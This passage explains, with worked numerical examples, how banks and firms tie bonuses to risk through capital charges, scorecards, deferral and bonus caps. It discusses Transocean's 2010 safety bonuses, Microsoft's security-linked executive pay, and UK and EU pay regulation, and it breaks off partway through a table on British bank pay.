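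Banks can use stress tests, which estimate losses in imagined crises, and some add a surcharge for tail risk to the cost of capital. But many different improbable events can cause an extreme loss, and the Committee expected stress tests to miss some of them. Kimball notes that extreme bank results are more common than the normal distribution (bell curve) implies, so a bank that relies on that distribution may underestimate its chance of running out of capital.

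The Basel Committee's 2009 survey found that banks' checks on their capital models were good at showing whether a model responded to differences in risk, but poor at showing whether it was accurate overall or for extreme losses. The Committee considered relative accuracy mostly enough for judging performance, but it isn't enough for setting bonuses. A model that charges 5 million for the risky trade and nothing for the safe one ranks them correctly, but the trader still makes the wrong choice.

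Errors in the model don't cancel out either, because traders choose what to trade. Suppose two risky trades should each carry a charge of 25 million, but the model's charges are 5 million for one and 45 million for the other. The average charge is correct, but a trader who knows the charges will pick the trade with the 5 million charge and earn 1.43 million on average.

### Estimates that staff can influence

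Once a risk estimate affects bonuses, the people it applies to have a reason to argue for a lower one. If the trader persuades the bank to lower the estimated chance of loss from 5% to 1%, the trader's average bonus rises from nothing to 1.43 million a year. The risk analyst who correctly defends the 5% estimate may gain nothing.

In 2009 the Basel Committee cited anecdotal evidence that pay got managers involved in the technical details of how their bank allocated capital. Some of that involvement may improve the model, since managers know their business. But in 2011 the Committee warned that a capital charge could encourage staff to minimise the capital attributed to their unit. They might do so by taking less risk, or by finding risks the model underestimates.

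Hedges and controls give staff another way to reduce the charge. A hedge that looks perfect in the model may fail in a crisis, so a bank that accepts it at face value will charge too little. The Committee warned against relying fully on such protections when assessing risk. It thought measuring risk before any protection was probably better, at least for identifying who was taking the risk. It also wanted banks to be able to verify their risk measures independently, and to pay risk staff in ways that didn't compromise their independence.

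### A crude charge fixed in advance

Despite these problems, a charge can be badly wrong and still change the trader's choice. The correct charge for the risky trade is 25 million, but any charge above 9.5 million would deter the trader, so the bank could underestimate the expected loss by 60% and the charge would still work.

The bank could even set the charge without estimating the chance of loss. Suppose it announces at the start of the year that it will deduct 2% of the most a trade could lose. The charge on the risky trade is then 10 million, which reduces the trader's average bonus to 0.95 million, just below the 1.0 million from the safe trade. A 3% rate would reduce the average bonus from the risky trade to 0.48 million and leave more room for error.

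The 2% rule also stops some good trades. If the chance of loss is 1%, the rule still makes the trader choose the safe trade, which costs the bank 4.8 million a year on average. If the chance is 5%, the rule saves the bank 16 million. The rule is therefore better than no charge if more than about 23% (4.8 ÷ 20.8) of the trades it stops have a 5% chance of loss rather than 1%.

A more accurate charge may deter less if the bank calculates it only at the end of the year, after the trader has made the trade. A trader who knows that the bank might deduct the full 25 million will still find the risky trade more attractive unless they think the chance of that deduction is above about 47%.

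The Basel Committee's reasoning supports fixing the rules early. It wanted banks to define performance measures and their effect on pay at the start of the year. It thought ex-ante adjustments influenced risk-taking more immediately than later ones, partly because employees discount deferred pay. But it also found that ex-ante adjustments were often unreliable and that short-term performance measures could overwhelm them, so it recommended using later adjustments as well. Its report draws on supervisors' reviews of pay schemes, which don't show whether traders respond differently to a crude charge than to a precise one. The case for the crude charge depends mainly on the arithmetic and the assumption that traders know the rule and believe the bank will apply it.

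Someone still has to decide the most a trade could lose. This is easy for a contract that insures a bond, because the seller can't lose more than the amount insured, but some contracts have no upper limit on losses. Traders would also have a reason to look for trades whose maximum loss the bank had set too low. The bank can correct the rule as it learns, and the Committee wanted banks to update their stress assumptions frequently. But each revision gives staff another chance to argue for a lower charge, and revisions during the year would make it harder for traders to know what a trade will cost them.

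Deducting the cost of risk in advance is most useful for losses that take longer to appear than a bank can reasonably defer pay. The Committee gave the example of mortgages, where a bank is unlikely to defer a bonus until the end of the loan, and suggested taking the expected loss into account when setting the bonus.

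## Safety and risk measures in bonus scorecards

A firm can deduct the cost of a risk from profit only if it can estimate that cost in money. This is hard to do for the chance that an oil well will blow out in a given year, or that hackers will break into a software company. Many firms instead add a safety or risk item to a scorecard, a weighted list of financial and nonfinancial measures whose combined score sets the bonus. The item's effect on the bonus depends first on how it enters the calculation.

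### Weights, gates and multipliers

Suppose a scorecard gives 70 points for financial results, 20 for customers and staff, and 10 for risk, and a manager who meets every target gets a bonus of 100. A gamble that raised the financial score by half and cut the risk score to zero would bring the total to 70 × 1.5 + 20 + 0 = 125. The manager would lose every risk point and still earn a quarter more.

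The firm could instead use the risk item as a multiplier, a factor applied to the whole bonus. The financial and customer items add up to 90 points in a normal year and 125 with the gamble. If the firm halves the bonus after a serious risk failure, the gamble leaves the manager with 62.5 points instead of 90. A gate, a condition the manager must meet to get any bonus, is stricter still.

| Form of the risk item | Bonus without the gamble | Bonus if the firm spots the gamble | Chance of being caught that deters the manager |
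|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 10 points | 100 | 125 | None is high enough |
| Multiplier of 0.5 | 90 | 62.5 | Above 56% |
| Gate | 90 | 0 | Above 28% |

The last column allows for gambles that nobody notices. A manager who gambles and is not caught earns 125 under the multiplier or the gate. The average bonus under the multiplier is therefore 125 − 62.5 × the chance of being caught, which is below 90 when that chance is above 56%.

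A weighted item can work if the weight is large enough. If the firm keeps 20 points for customers and staff and splits the other 80 between financial results and risk, it needs to give risk about 27 points to deter this gamble, and 40 to deter one that doubles the financial score. A multiplier deters large gambles better because the penalty grows with the bonus. With a multiplier of 0.5, the gamble raises the bonus only if it lifts the financial score to about 2.3 times its normal level, and many schemes cap that score at twice the target.

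The same contrast appears in the two-trade example, where the risky trade pays the trader 2 million in a good year. A risk item worth a tenth of the bonus takes away 200,000, which leaves an average of 1.71 million, still well above the 1.0 million from the safe trade. A multiplier of 0.5 cuts the average to 0.95 million, just low enough to make the safe trade the better choice. Both calculations assume that someone marks the trader down for taking the risk, even in a good year. If the score falls only after a loss, it has no effect because the trader gets no bonus that year anyway.

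Gates have drawbacks too. They give managers no reason to be safer than the gate requires, or to be safe for the rest of the year once they have failed it. Because so much money depends on one pass-or-fail decision, staff have a strong reason to hide failures. The firm also has to set the condition strictly enough that some people will fail it.

### The multitask problem

Even a heavily weighted scorecard item rewards only what it measures. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, models how a bonus makes people work harder and changes how they divide their time between tasks. If the firm can measure one task but not another, a larger bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. Their best-known example is a teacher who spends less time teaching creative thinking because their pay depends on test results.

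A hypothetical rig manager has ten hours a week to spend on safety. An hour spent preventing slips and cuts reduces the injury count and adds 100 to the manager's expected bonus. An hour spent testing the equipment that seals the well in an emergency adds only 5, because a blowout is very unlikely in any one year. If the manager cares only about the bonus, all ten hours go to preventing slips and cuts. Doubling the weight on safety raises the two rewards to 200 and 10, but the manager still spends all ten hours the same way.

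Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for time. In the extreme case, the firm should pay a fixed salary. This works only if staff will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a bonus, which is plausible for many professionals but not all. A firm that can't measure catastrophic risk may therefore do better to shrink the bonus for profit than to add a safety item that measures something else.

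### Transocean's safety bonuses for 2010

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people, including nine employees of its operator, Transocean. Oil flowed from the well for months. The following spring, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" and paid its executives bonuses that partly rewarded safety.

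After the US securities regulator asked for an explanation, Transocean (2011) described the formula. Safety made up 25% of the bonus, split equally between two rates. The first was the number of injuries and illnesses that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one case, the same as an injury that kept someone off normal duties.

The second rate was meant to measure how severe each incident could have been. The managers responsible for the rig or site used a calculator to give each incident a severity value, and the company reviewed their work. An incident that could have needed only minor first aid scored 1, and one that could have killed someone scored 30. That was the maximum, even for an incident that could have killed a whole crew or released oil from a well into the sea.

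Barr (2011) wrote in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* that these statistics ignored the 11 deaths. The method did count deaths, but a few cases hardly change the average in a company of this size. If Transocean's staff had worked 40 million hours that year (an illustrative figure), nine deaths would have added only 0.045 to an injury rate of 0.74. One incident with the maximum severity value would have added 0.15 to a severity rate of 35.4, which was 2.6 below the target.

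The table shows how the executives' bonuses came to 44.8% of their target.

| Measure | Weight | Score by formula | Score used | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 95.2% | 0% | 0 |
| Severity rate | 12.5% | 134.8% | 134.8% | 16.8 |
| Cash flow after a capital charge | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | 187% | 187% | 28.0 |

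(Transocean put the software score at 173%, but the results it listed for training, timing and reliability work out at 187%, which fits the total.)

The formula alone would have paid 115% of the target for safety. The chief executive recommended a cut because of the deaths, and the board's compensation committee set the injury score to zero but left the severity score unchanged. This reduced the whole bonus from about 57% of target to 45%. Low cash flow reduced it by much more, because executives needed at least $750 million to earn anything for that measure and the company generated $226 million.

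The chief executive's total bonus was $374,062, in a package worth $5.8 million, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). About $140,000 of the bonus was for safety, and the committee's cut cost him about $100,000, or less than 2% of the package. In February 2011 the committee raised his salary by $200,000, citing what competitors paid. After the press coverage, the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, according to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

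The committee had been harsher in 2009, when it cancelled the executives' entire bonuses after deaths in four regions within a short time. In 2008 it had paid nothing for safety because of deaths that year. In effect, it treated deaths as a gate in 2009 but as a weighted item in 2010, even though the 2010 accident killed far more people than an injury target could reflect. Executives could not know in advance which treatment would apply.

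Replacing injury counts with a count of blowouts wouldn't have fixed the formula. Transocean had about 120 other rigs. If each rig had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a blowout each year, the fleet would have no blowouts in 89% of years. If careless managers doubled that chance, it would still have none in 78% of years. A bonus that depends on whether a blowout happens therefore pays careless managers nearly as often as careful ones.

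Scoring precautions gives the firm more data. It could count overdue maintenance on emergency equipment, failed pressure tests, or work that continued after a warning. These happen often enough to distinguish one rig from another. Such measures help only if they are connected to the disaster the firm fears, and staff can learn to score well without making the rig safer. Someone must also judge how serious each failure was.

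### How evaluators use scorecards

Most scorecards leave part of the score to a superior, who may not use all the measures on the list. Marlys Lipe and Steven Salterio tested this in *The Balanced Scorecard* (2000), an experiment in which 58 MBA students played a senior executive at a clothing company and rated the managers of two divisions. Each division had 16 measures, eight common to both divisions and eight unique to that division.

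Lipe and Salterio varied which division did better on the common measures and which did better on its unique ones. The students' ratings followed the common measures, and the unique ones had no detectable effect. One likely reason is that comparing two people on the same measure is easier than judging each on a different one.

The most informative risk measures often apply to only some divisions, whereas financial results are usually common to all of them. A trading desk can break its position limits and a drilling rig can skip a pressure test, but the accounts department has no obvious equivalent of either. If executives behave like the students, they will give these measures less weight than the scorecard's designers intended. But the students had no stake in the result and didn't know the divisions as a real executive would.

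In *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer found a similar pattern at a real firm, a large financial services company that had started using a scorecard to set its branch managers' bonuses. The scorecard included financial results, customers, staff and internal controls, and superiors decided how much each measure counted. The researchers compared the managers' ratings and bonuses with their branches' results on each measure.

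Superiors gave most of the weight to financial results, although the scorecard was meant to balance them against other goals. They also considered factors that weren't on the scorecard and changed their criteria from one quarter to the next. They ignored some measures that predicted the branches' future financial results and rewarded others that didn't predict any outcome the firm wanted. Many branch managers complained of favouritism and said they didn't know what would earn them a bonus. The company eventually replaced the scorecard with a formula based only on revenue.

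This evidence comes from one company, and the branch managers' superiors may have known things about the branches that the data didn't show. With a fixed weight, the managers would at least have known what counted, though a fixed weight on revenue alone brings back the problem the scorecard was meant to solve.

### Microsoft's security-linked pay

In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read US officials' messages. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable, according to VietnamPlus' *Dấu ấn điều hành của CEO Satya Nadella tại Microsoft*. The panel also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. By then, Russian hackers had also broken into the email accounts of Microsoft's leaders.

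In *Security above all else*, a post from May 2024, Microsoft's head of security, Charlie Bell, promised to base part of senior leaders' pay on progress in the Secure Future Initiative, the company's programme of security improvements. In June, Microsoft's president said that from July security would determine a third of each senior leader's individual performance evaluation for the bonus, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts*.

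Security made up a third of the non-financial evaluation of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, but a much smaller part of his cash bonus, and the bonus was a small part of his pay. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) reports that financial results set 70% of the bonus for the year to June 2025. Security, culture, and a combined category for products and customers set 10% each. His target bonus was three times his $2.5 million salary, or $7.5 million, so the security item was worth $750,000 at target.

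The board scored each category out of 200%. It gave Nadella 140% for security, 155% for culture and 160% for products and customers. The table compares the security item with his total pay of $96.5 million, a figure from Coacci (2025).

| Part of Nadella's 2025 pay | Amount | Share of total pay |
|---|---|---|
| Security item if scored 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Security item as scored, 140% | $1.05 million | 1.1% |
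| Security item if scored 200% | $1.5 million | 1.6% |
| Whole cash bonus | $9.56 million | 9.9% |
| Share awards | over $84 million | about 87% |

A complete failure on security would have cost Nadella 1.1% of his pay. He could have made up for it by raising the financial score from 117% to 137%. If the board had applied a multiplier of 0.5 to both the bonus and the share awards, the same failure would have cost him about $47 million.

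The value of the stock in the table includes parts of earlier awards and depends on estimates of future performance. The security item is still only 1.25% of his target pay of $60 million. The percentage is slightly larger for other senior executives, because individual performance sets half of their bonus. For the chief financial officer, a third of that half is about $417,000, or 1.8% of her target pay.

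The number of shares Nadella receives depends on revenue growth in cloud services, consumer services and Xbox, and on how Microsoft's shareholder return ranks against other large companies'. If Microsoft's return moves from the middle of the ranking to the top fifth, he gets 50% more shares, worth $25 million on his $50 million target award. His security score doesn't affect the number of shares, and raising it from 100% to 200% adds $750,000 to his pay.

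A bad enough breach could drive away Microsoft's customers and lower its share price, so Nadella's shares also give him a reason to care about security. But in the year of the two intrusions, revenue grew by 16% and his total pay rose by more than 60%, to $79 million, as Pringle (2024) reported in *Satya Nadella asked Microsoft to reduce his pay*. Shareholders seem to have lost little from the intrusions, and much of the harm fell on the people whose email the hackers read.

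The security score was the lowest of the three, but it was still 40% above target, a little over a year after the government panel's report. Generous ratings are common wherever people judge colleagues. To explain the score, the board cited work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers, progress in all six areas of the programme, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. Most of this describes work done and doesn't show how much harder Microsoft became to attack.

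Companies have a good reason to score work done instead of breaches. If they reward executives for a year without incidents, they may pay them before discovering that hackers are already inside. Patrick Niemann of the consulting firm EY gave HR Brew this example, and IBM estimates that firms take more than 200 days to detect and contain a breach. At that pace, a breach that begins in the second half of the year could continue past the year's end. An incident target also gives staff a reason to look less hard for breaches. The best measures would fall between work done and breaches, such as how many weaknesses independent testers find and how quickly the company fixes them.

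Nadella's bonus cut in 2024 was more than five times what he would have lost under the new rule in 2025 if he had scored zero for security. He had asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million, equivalent to a multiplier of 0.49. But no rule required the cut, so it can't have influenced decisions made before the breaches.

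For the year to June 2026, Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, linked the fall partly to weaker Xbox revenue, which she reported had also reduced his cash bonus. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* put the bonus at $10.3 million, more than the year before, so weaker Xbox revenue can only have made it smaller than it would otherwise have been. Neither article gives a security score. If the 10% weight and the $7.5 million target stayed the same, the security item was worth 0.8% of his total pay at target and at most 1.7%.

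Microsoft now also includes a "Security Core Priority" in every employee's performance review, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. Managers are supposed to consider it when deciding bonuses, which is looser than a fixed weight. The priority may matter more for an engineer than for Nadella, since the engineer decides whether to fix a flaw or ship a feature, and a poor review can affect promotion as well as the bonus.

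The engineer's choice will depend on what else the review rewards. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* reports that Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, recently announced larger share awards for its strongest performers and tougher conversations for those who fall short. If managers judge strong performance mainly by new products and revenue, the larger awards will pull effort away from security work, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. The same awards could strengthen security work if managers count a prevented breach as an achievement, but a prevented breach is much harder to see than a new product.

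## Deferred pay and bonus caps

A firm that can't price a risk in advance, or find a good way to score it, can defer the bonus and cancel some or all of it if a loss appears. This takes much less foresight than a risk charge, but it works only if the loss appears before the bonus is paid and the unpaid amount is large enough to matter to the employee.

### What the delay adds

Deferring pay restrains risk-taking only if the bank can cancel the pay after a loss. If a bank promises a trader 2 million in three years on the sole condition that the trader still works there, the trader forfeits the money by resigning but not by losing 500 million. Such retention pay encourages people to stay, whatever risks they take.

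Regulators have also imposed retention periods, during which employees can't sell shares that have already vested. These periods only expose the employee to the share price for longer. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, points out in *CP16/24* (2024) that they don't give the bank more time to cancel an award.

The effect of deferred pay also depends on its form. Cash keeps its value unless the bank cancels it. Shares lose value automatically after a loss, but in a large bank the effect on one trader is tiny. If a trader holds 6 million of unvested shares in a bank worth 50 billion, a loss of 500 million takes about 1% off the share price and costs the trader 60,000. Debt-like pay, such as a pension that the bank might be unable to honour, loses value only when the bank comes close to failing. It may restrain a chief executive, whose decisions can make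 the bank fail, but it does little to restrain a single trader. Deferred pay therefore restrains most staff through the threat that the bank will cancel it.

### Deferral in the two-trade example

Suppose any loss on the risky trade stays hidden for two years. Without deferral, the trader collects the 2 million bonus every time. A bank that holds the bonus back for three years can cancel it in the 5% of cases where a loss emerges, which lowers the average bonus to 1.9 million. That is still nearly twice the 1.0 million from the safe trade, because the trader forfeits only the bonus and doesn't share the loss.

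The bank can deter the trader more strongly by threatening to cancel all unpaid bonuses after a loss, including those from other years. Suppose the trader makes the risky trade every year, any loss appears in the year of the trade, and the bank defers the whole bonus for three years. The trader then receives each year's bonus only if there is no loss that year or in the following three. The chance of that is 0.95⁴, or 81%, so the average bonus is 1.63 million.

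| Years of deferral | Average bonus from the risky trade | Bonus from the safe trade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 million | 1.0 million |
| 3 | 1.63 million | 1.0 million |
| 4 | 1.55 million | 1.0 million |
| 7 | 1.33 million | 1.0 million |
| 10 | 1.14 million | 1.0 million |
| 13 | 0.98 million | 1.0 million |

With n years of deferral, the average is 2 × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹ million, which first falls below 1.0 million at 13 years. The table leaves out the trader's preference for being paid sooner. That preference would reduce the value of both bonuses by the same proportion, so it wouldn't change which trade pays better.

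The table compares a career of risky trades with a career of safe ones. Deterring a trader from taking a single gamble and then going back to safe trades still requires a penalty of more than 18 million, so the trader must have more than that in unpaid bonuses to lose. Under a three-year deferral, a trader who has made the risky trade successfully for three years has 6 million at stake, one who has made safe trades has 3 million, and a new recruit has nothing.

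Three years of deferral still reduces the advantage of the risky trade from 0.9 million to 0.63 million, which makes other methods more effective. The bank would need a risk charge of about 7.7 million to make the trader choose the safe trade, compared with 9.5 million without deferral.

### What the rules require

After the crisis, regulators made deferral compulsory for many bankers. The Financial Stability Forum, whose principles on pay came out in 2009, became the Financial Stability Board in April that year. As Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) outline in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, the Board's standards cover three areas:

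- **Governance:** banks should treat pay as part of risk management and monitor how their pay systems work.
- **Alignment with risk:** banks should adjust pay for risk, penalise poor performance, and defer it for a period that reflects how long the risks take to emerge. The mix of cash and shares should depend on the employee's role.
- **Supervision and disclosure:** supervisors should review pay systems and act on deficiencies, and banks should publish enough for outsiders to judge them.

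The standards led to binding rules in the EU. A 2013 directive required banks to defer at least 40% of variable pay for at least three to five years, according to *Bonus Caps, Deferrals, and Bankers' Risk-Taking* (Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan, 2016). A later revision raised the three-year minimum to four. The rules apply to "material risk takers", the employees whose work materially affects the bank's risk.

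Britain at first required three years of deferral. A parliamentary commission then called for regulators to defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years, because problems in banking can take that long to appear. In 2015 the PRA introduced a minimum of seven years for the most senior managers. The PRA's *PS21/25* reversed much of this in October 2025.

| UK rule | Before October 2025 | Now |
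|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral, higher-paid senior managers | 7 years | 4 years |
| Minimum deferral, other material risk takers | Generally 4 or 5 years | 4 years |
| Earliest payment of deferred pay to higher-paid senior managers | Year 3 | Year 1 |
| Share of a large bonus that the bank must defer | 60% of the whole bonus | 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest |
| Ban on selling deferred shares after vesting | 6 to 12 months | None |

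The new terms weaken the threat, but even the old threat was too weak to change the trader's choice in the two-trade example. Suppose the trader's 2 million bonus is in pounds and the bank pays the deferred part in equal yearly instalments. Under the new rules, the bank defers £1.07 million of the bonus, and the risky trade earns the trader £1.78 million on average. With 60% deferred over five years, the average was £1.74 million. Even a senior manager on the old seven-year terms would have averaged £1.64 million from the risky trade, compared with £1.0 million from the safe one.

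The regulators wanted to make British banks more competitive in hiring. They also relied on the PRA's internal analysis of how long bad outcomes take to come to light. In that analysis, 70% came to light within four years of the decision but fewer than half within three, so more than a fifth came to light in the fourth year. If a bank pays a four-year award in equal yearly instalments, only the last quarter of the deferred part is still unpaid during that year.

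The PRA allows the bank to make up for this by cutting bonuses from later years. The analysis also counts only discovered outcomes, so it probably understates how many take longer than four years.

Banks can apply the shorter periods to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid. A senior manager with a seven-year award from early 2024 could now receive all of it by 2028 instead of 2031. People who took risks expecting their pay to be at stake for seven years can get it early, and people given long deferrals in future may expect those to be shortened too.

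### Why a strict rule can backfire

These calculations assume a bonus of 10% of profit whatever the deferral rule, but a real bank would redesign its pay in response to the rule. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) model that response in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*.

In the model, a bank manager puts some effort into managing risk. Shareholders can't see this effort, but it makes the bank less likely to fail, and the effect lasts for years. The longer the bank survives, the stronger the evidence that the manager was careful. Shareholders therefore promise a bonus if the bank survives until a chosen date. A later date gives better evidence, but the manager is impatient and values a delayed bonus less.

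Without a deferral rule, shareholders choose the bonus and payment date that get the effort they want at the lowest cost. They want too little effort because they expect the government to bear part of the cost if the bank fails. A deferral rule makes some pay packages more expensive, as a tax would, but doesn't change how much effort shareholders want at a given cost. Effort rises only if the rule makes low effort more expensive relative to high effort.

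A rule that delays pay slightly longer than the bank would choose raises effort if the manager has good enough job offers elsewhere. Those offers determine how much the whole pay package must be worth, so shareholders can get more effort only by making the pay depend on the bank surviving for longer. Packages that produce high effort therefore already pay late, and the rule raises the cost only of packages that produce less effort. If the manager lacks such offers, shareholders can also get more effort by paying a larger bonus. The same rule may then raise or lower effort, depending on how evidence about the manager's work builds up over time.

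In the model, a long enough deferral always lowers effort, because greater effort requires a larger bonus and a larger bonus costs more to delay. Suppose a manager wants 10% more for each year of waiting, while shareholders don't mind when they pay. Moderate effort requires a bonus worth 1 million to the manager today, and great effort requires one worth 2 million. Delaying the bonus by a year then costs shareholders an extra 100,000 for moderate effort and 200,000 for great effort.

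| | Paid at once | Deferred for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moderate care | 1 million | 2.6 million |
| Cost of great care | 2 million | 5.2 million |
| Extra cost of great care | 1 million | 2.6 million |

If great care is worth an extra 2 million to shareholders, they will pay for it without the rule but settle for moderate care under the rule. The example ignores the fact that ten years of survival provides better evidence, which would let the bank offer a smaller bonus. Hoffmann and colleagues show that the cost of delay outweighs this advantage once the deferral is long enough. To tell whether seven years is too long, a regulator would need to know how impatient bankers are and how quickly their mistakes come to light.

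Banks can also replace bonuses with salary, which they pay whether or not a loss appears. The PRA supported shorter deferral by citing a Bank of England working paper by Sakalauskaite and Harris, which suggests that longer deferral led British banks to raise total pay and give more of it as fixed pay. If a seven-year deferral rule makes a bank move half of a banker's bonus into salary, the bank can cancel only half as much.

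The model also implies that deferral is sufficient on its own only when shareholders' preferences are not too far from society's. Otherwise, regulators need capital rules that make shareholders bear more of the losses.

### Evidence that longer waits reduce risk

Jokivuolle and colleagues fitted a model of chief executives' bonuses to data on 85 American banks from 2004 to 2006. A bonus that cannot fall below zero works like a share option, whose value rises when the share price is more volatile, so the executive gains from making the bank's earnings more volatile.

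They represent deferral as a longer accrual period. The bank adds up its earnings over two or five years and pays one bonus on the total, so a loss in one year offsets gains in the others. In the two-trade example, a trader with a five-year period gets 10 million if there are no losses and nothing otherwise. The chance of no losses is 77%, so the average bonus is 1.55 million a year, the same as with four years of deferral.

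Longer accrual by itself had no effect on risk in the fitted model. It weakened the executive's incentive to take risks but didn't remove it, and because reducing the bank's risk also has a cost, the executive left the risk unchanged. This result applies to an executive who has already chosen how much risk to run. Longer accrual could still discourage an executive from raising the risk in the first place, since it makes volatility less rewarding. The model leaves out the power to cancel pay for losses on particular trades, and it measures volatility, not tail risk.

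Comparisons of real banks give deferral more support. Kolasinski and Yang found that American financial firms were more exposed to subprime mortgages and more likely to get into financial distress if their chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner, according to a summary in *Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026). But boards choose how long executives must wait, and a board that wants quick profits may both let them cash out early and push for risky lending.

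A change in the law is a better test, because boards don't choose it. Kleymenova and Tuna studied the 2010 UK code that made banks defer part of their bonuses for at least three years. After the change, British banks' contribution to the risk of the whole financial system fell relative to that of other British companies. De Angelis and colleagues note that this effect disappeared when British banks were compared with EU or American banks, possibly because regulation was changing in many countries at once.

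Deferral can also weaken incentives the bank wants to keep. In Cole, Kanz and Klapper's loan-officer experiment, performance pay did less to improve officers' judgement of borrowers when it was deferred. The bank there wanted officers to work harder at judging risk, which is different from wanting a trader to avoid a gamble.

### Leaving before the loss appears

In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a manager's offers from other firms make moderate deferral more effective, because those offers determine how much the bank has to pay. In practice, the manager can also accept an offer and leave. Sepe and Whitehead (2015) argue in *Paying for Risk* that staff below the executive level can take large risks, earn a reputation for high profits, and move before the losses appear to a new employer that can't yet see the risks behind those profits.

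Deferral should discourage employees from leaving, since they often forfeit unpaid bonuses when they resign. But the new employer can offer a buy-out, which replaces the deferred pay that the old employer cancels. Suppose a trader makes the risky trade every year and moves to a new bank every two years, and each new bank immediately pays the lost bonuses in cash. The trader keeps the first year's bonus if no loss appears within two years, and the second year's if none appears within one. The trader averages 1.85 million a year, compared with 1.63 million for someone who stays under a three-year deferral. Extending the deferral to 13 years makes no difference to the trader who moves, because each new bank still pays the lost bonuses when the trader joins.

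A buy-out is less harmful if the replacement pay carries the same conditions as the original. The PRA's rules require larger banks to match the original deferral and cancellation terms when they hire a material risk taker. Small banks are exempt because the regulators thought matching another bank's terms would be too costly and complex for them. Even with matching terms, the new employer has less reason to cancel pay over a competitor's loss.

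Sepe and Whitehead propose banning new employers from compensating recruits for losses connected with their previous work. They also want garden leave to be compulsory for some staff, who would stay at home on salary, without a bonus, before starting a new job. This would make leaving more expensive for those staff and give their next employer more time to find out how they made their profits.

A bank that imposed these terms alone would struggle to hire, so Sepe and Whitehead want regulators to impose them across the industry, including on hedge funds and insurers. The drawback is that careful employees would also find it harder to leave a bad employer. Banks also compete for staff with firms that such a rule might not cover. British banks told the PRA that seven-year deferral made it hard to recruit from abroad and from technology companies.

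### Capping the bonus instead

A bonus cap reduces the trader's gain in a good year, rather than increasing the loss in a bad year as deferral does. Suppose the bonus is capped at the trader's salary of 1 million. Both trades pay a bonus of 1 million in a good year, but the risky trade's bonus averages 0.95 million, so the trader prefers the safe one. The cap doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of a loss or wait for one to appear.

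Like a crude risk charge, the cap stops some gambles that are good for the owners, such as the risky trade with a 1% chance of loss. The trader also has no financial reason to earn the firm more than 10 million.

A bank can weaken the cap's effect by raising salaries. Suppose it previously paid the trader a salary of 0.5 million and an average bonus of 1.9 million. If it raises the salary to 1.2 million, the bonus can also reach 1.2 million, and the risky trade pays an average bonus of 1.14 million. The trader's total pay hardly changes, and the risky trade is again the better choice, but its advantage is now only 0.14 million. Three years of deferral, which would not be enough without the cap, would then reduce the risky trade's value to 0.98 million (0.95⁴ × 1.2), less than the 1 million from the safer trade.

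The European Parliament voted in April 2013 to limit bankers' variable pay to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders approved. Jokivuolle and colleagues estimated that a cap equal to salary would have reduced the volatility of American banks' earnings by 13% on average before the crisis. The estimated reduction ranged from zero to 100%, and the cap did not always reduce risk at the riskiest banks, where changing the level of risk was expensive. The cap still reduced volatility when they assumed that banks would raise salaries to keep expected pay the same. These figures come from simulations, and no American bank in the sample was subject to the cap.

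A bonus cap can fail to restrain risk-taking when the bonus depends on reaching a performance target. Colonnello and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Harris, Mercieca and others in which a cap greatly reduced risk-taking, but only when there was no such target. If the trader has to make 15 million to earn any bonus, the safe trade earns no bonus, and the trader will choose the risky one however low the cap is.

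Colonnello and colleagues studied executives at 45 large EU banks in 14 countries from 2010 to 2016. They compared executives whose contracts allowed bonuses above the new limit with those whose contracts already complied. Banks reduced the maximum bonuses of the affected executives and raised their fixed pay, leaving expected pay about the same. Talented executives didn't leave in large numbers, despite the industry's warnings. Departures rose mainly among chief executives of poorly performing banks.

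Banks with more affected executives did not become safer, and several measures of risk went up. One explanation is that a higher guaranteed salary makes cautious people more willing to take risks. However, the affected executives already differed from the others, and Colonnello and colleagues call their evidence on risk "only suggestive" in the published version of the study, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (2023). They also found that the overall link between pay and performance hardly changed. The study shows that banks could comply with the cap without changing incentives much, but it is weaker evidence of what a cap would do if it did change them.

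Britain had opposed the cap from the start because it expected banks to raise fixed pay, which they can't cut after a loss. It abolished the cap on 31 October 2023. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, said in *PS23/15* (2023) that the change should make more pay subject to rules such as deferral. Barclays told its senior bankers that they could now earn bonuses of up to ten times their salary, up from twice.

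De Angelis and colleagues compared British banks with EU banks, which still have the cap, before and after the plan's announcement in 2022 and the final decision in 2023. The table shows the changes at British banks relative to EU banks.

| Measure | Change after the UK removed the cap |
|---|---|
| Total pay per top manager | Up 18.7% |
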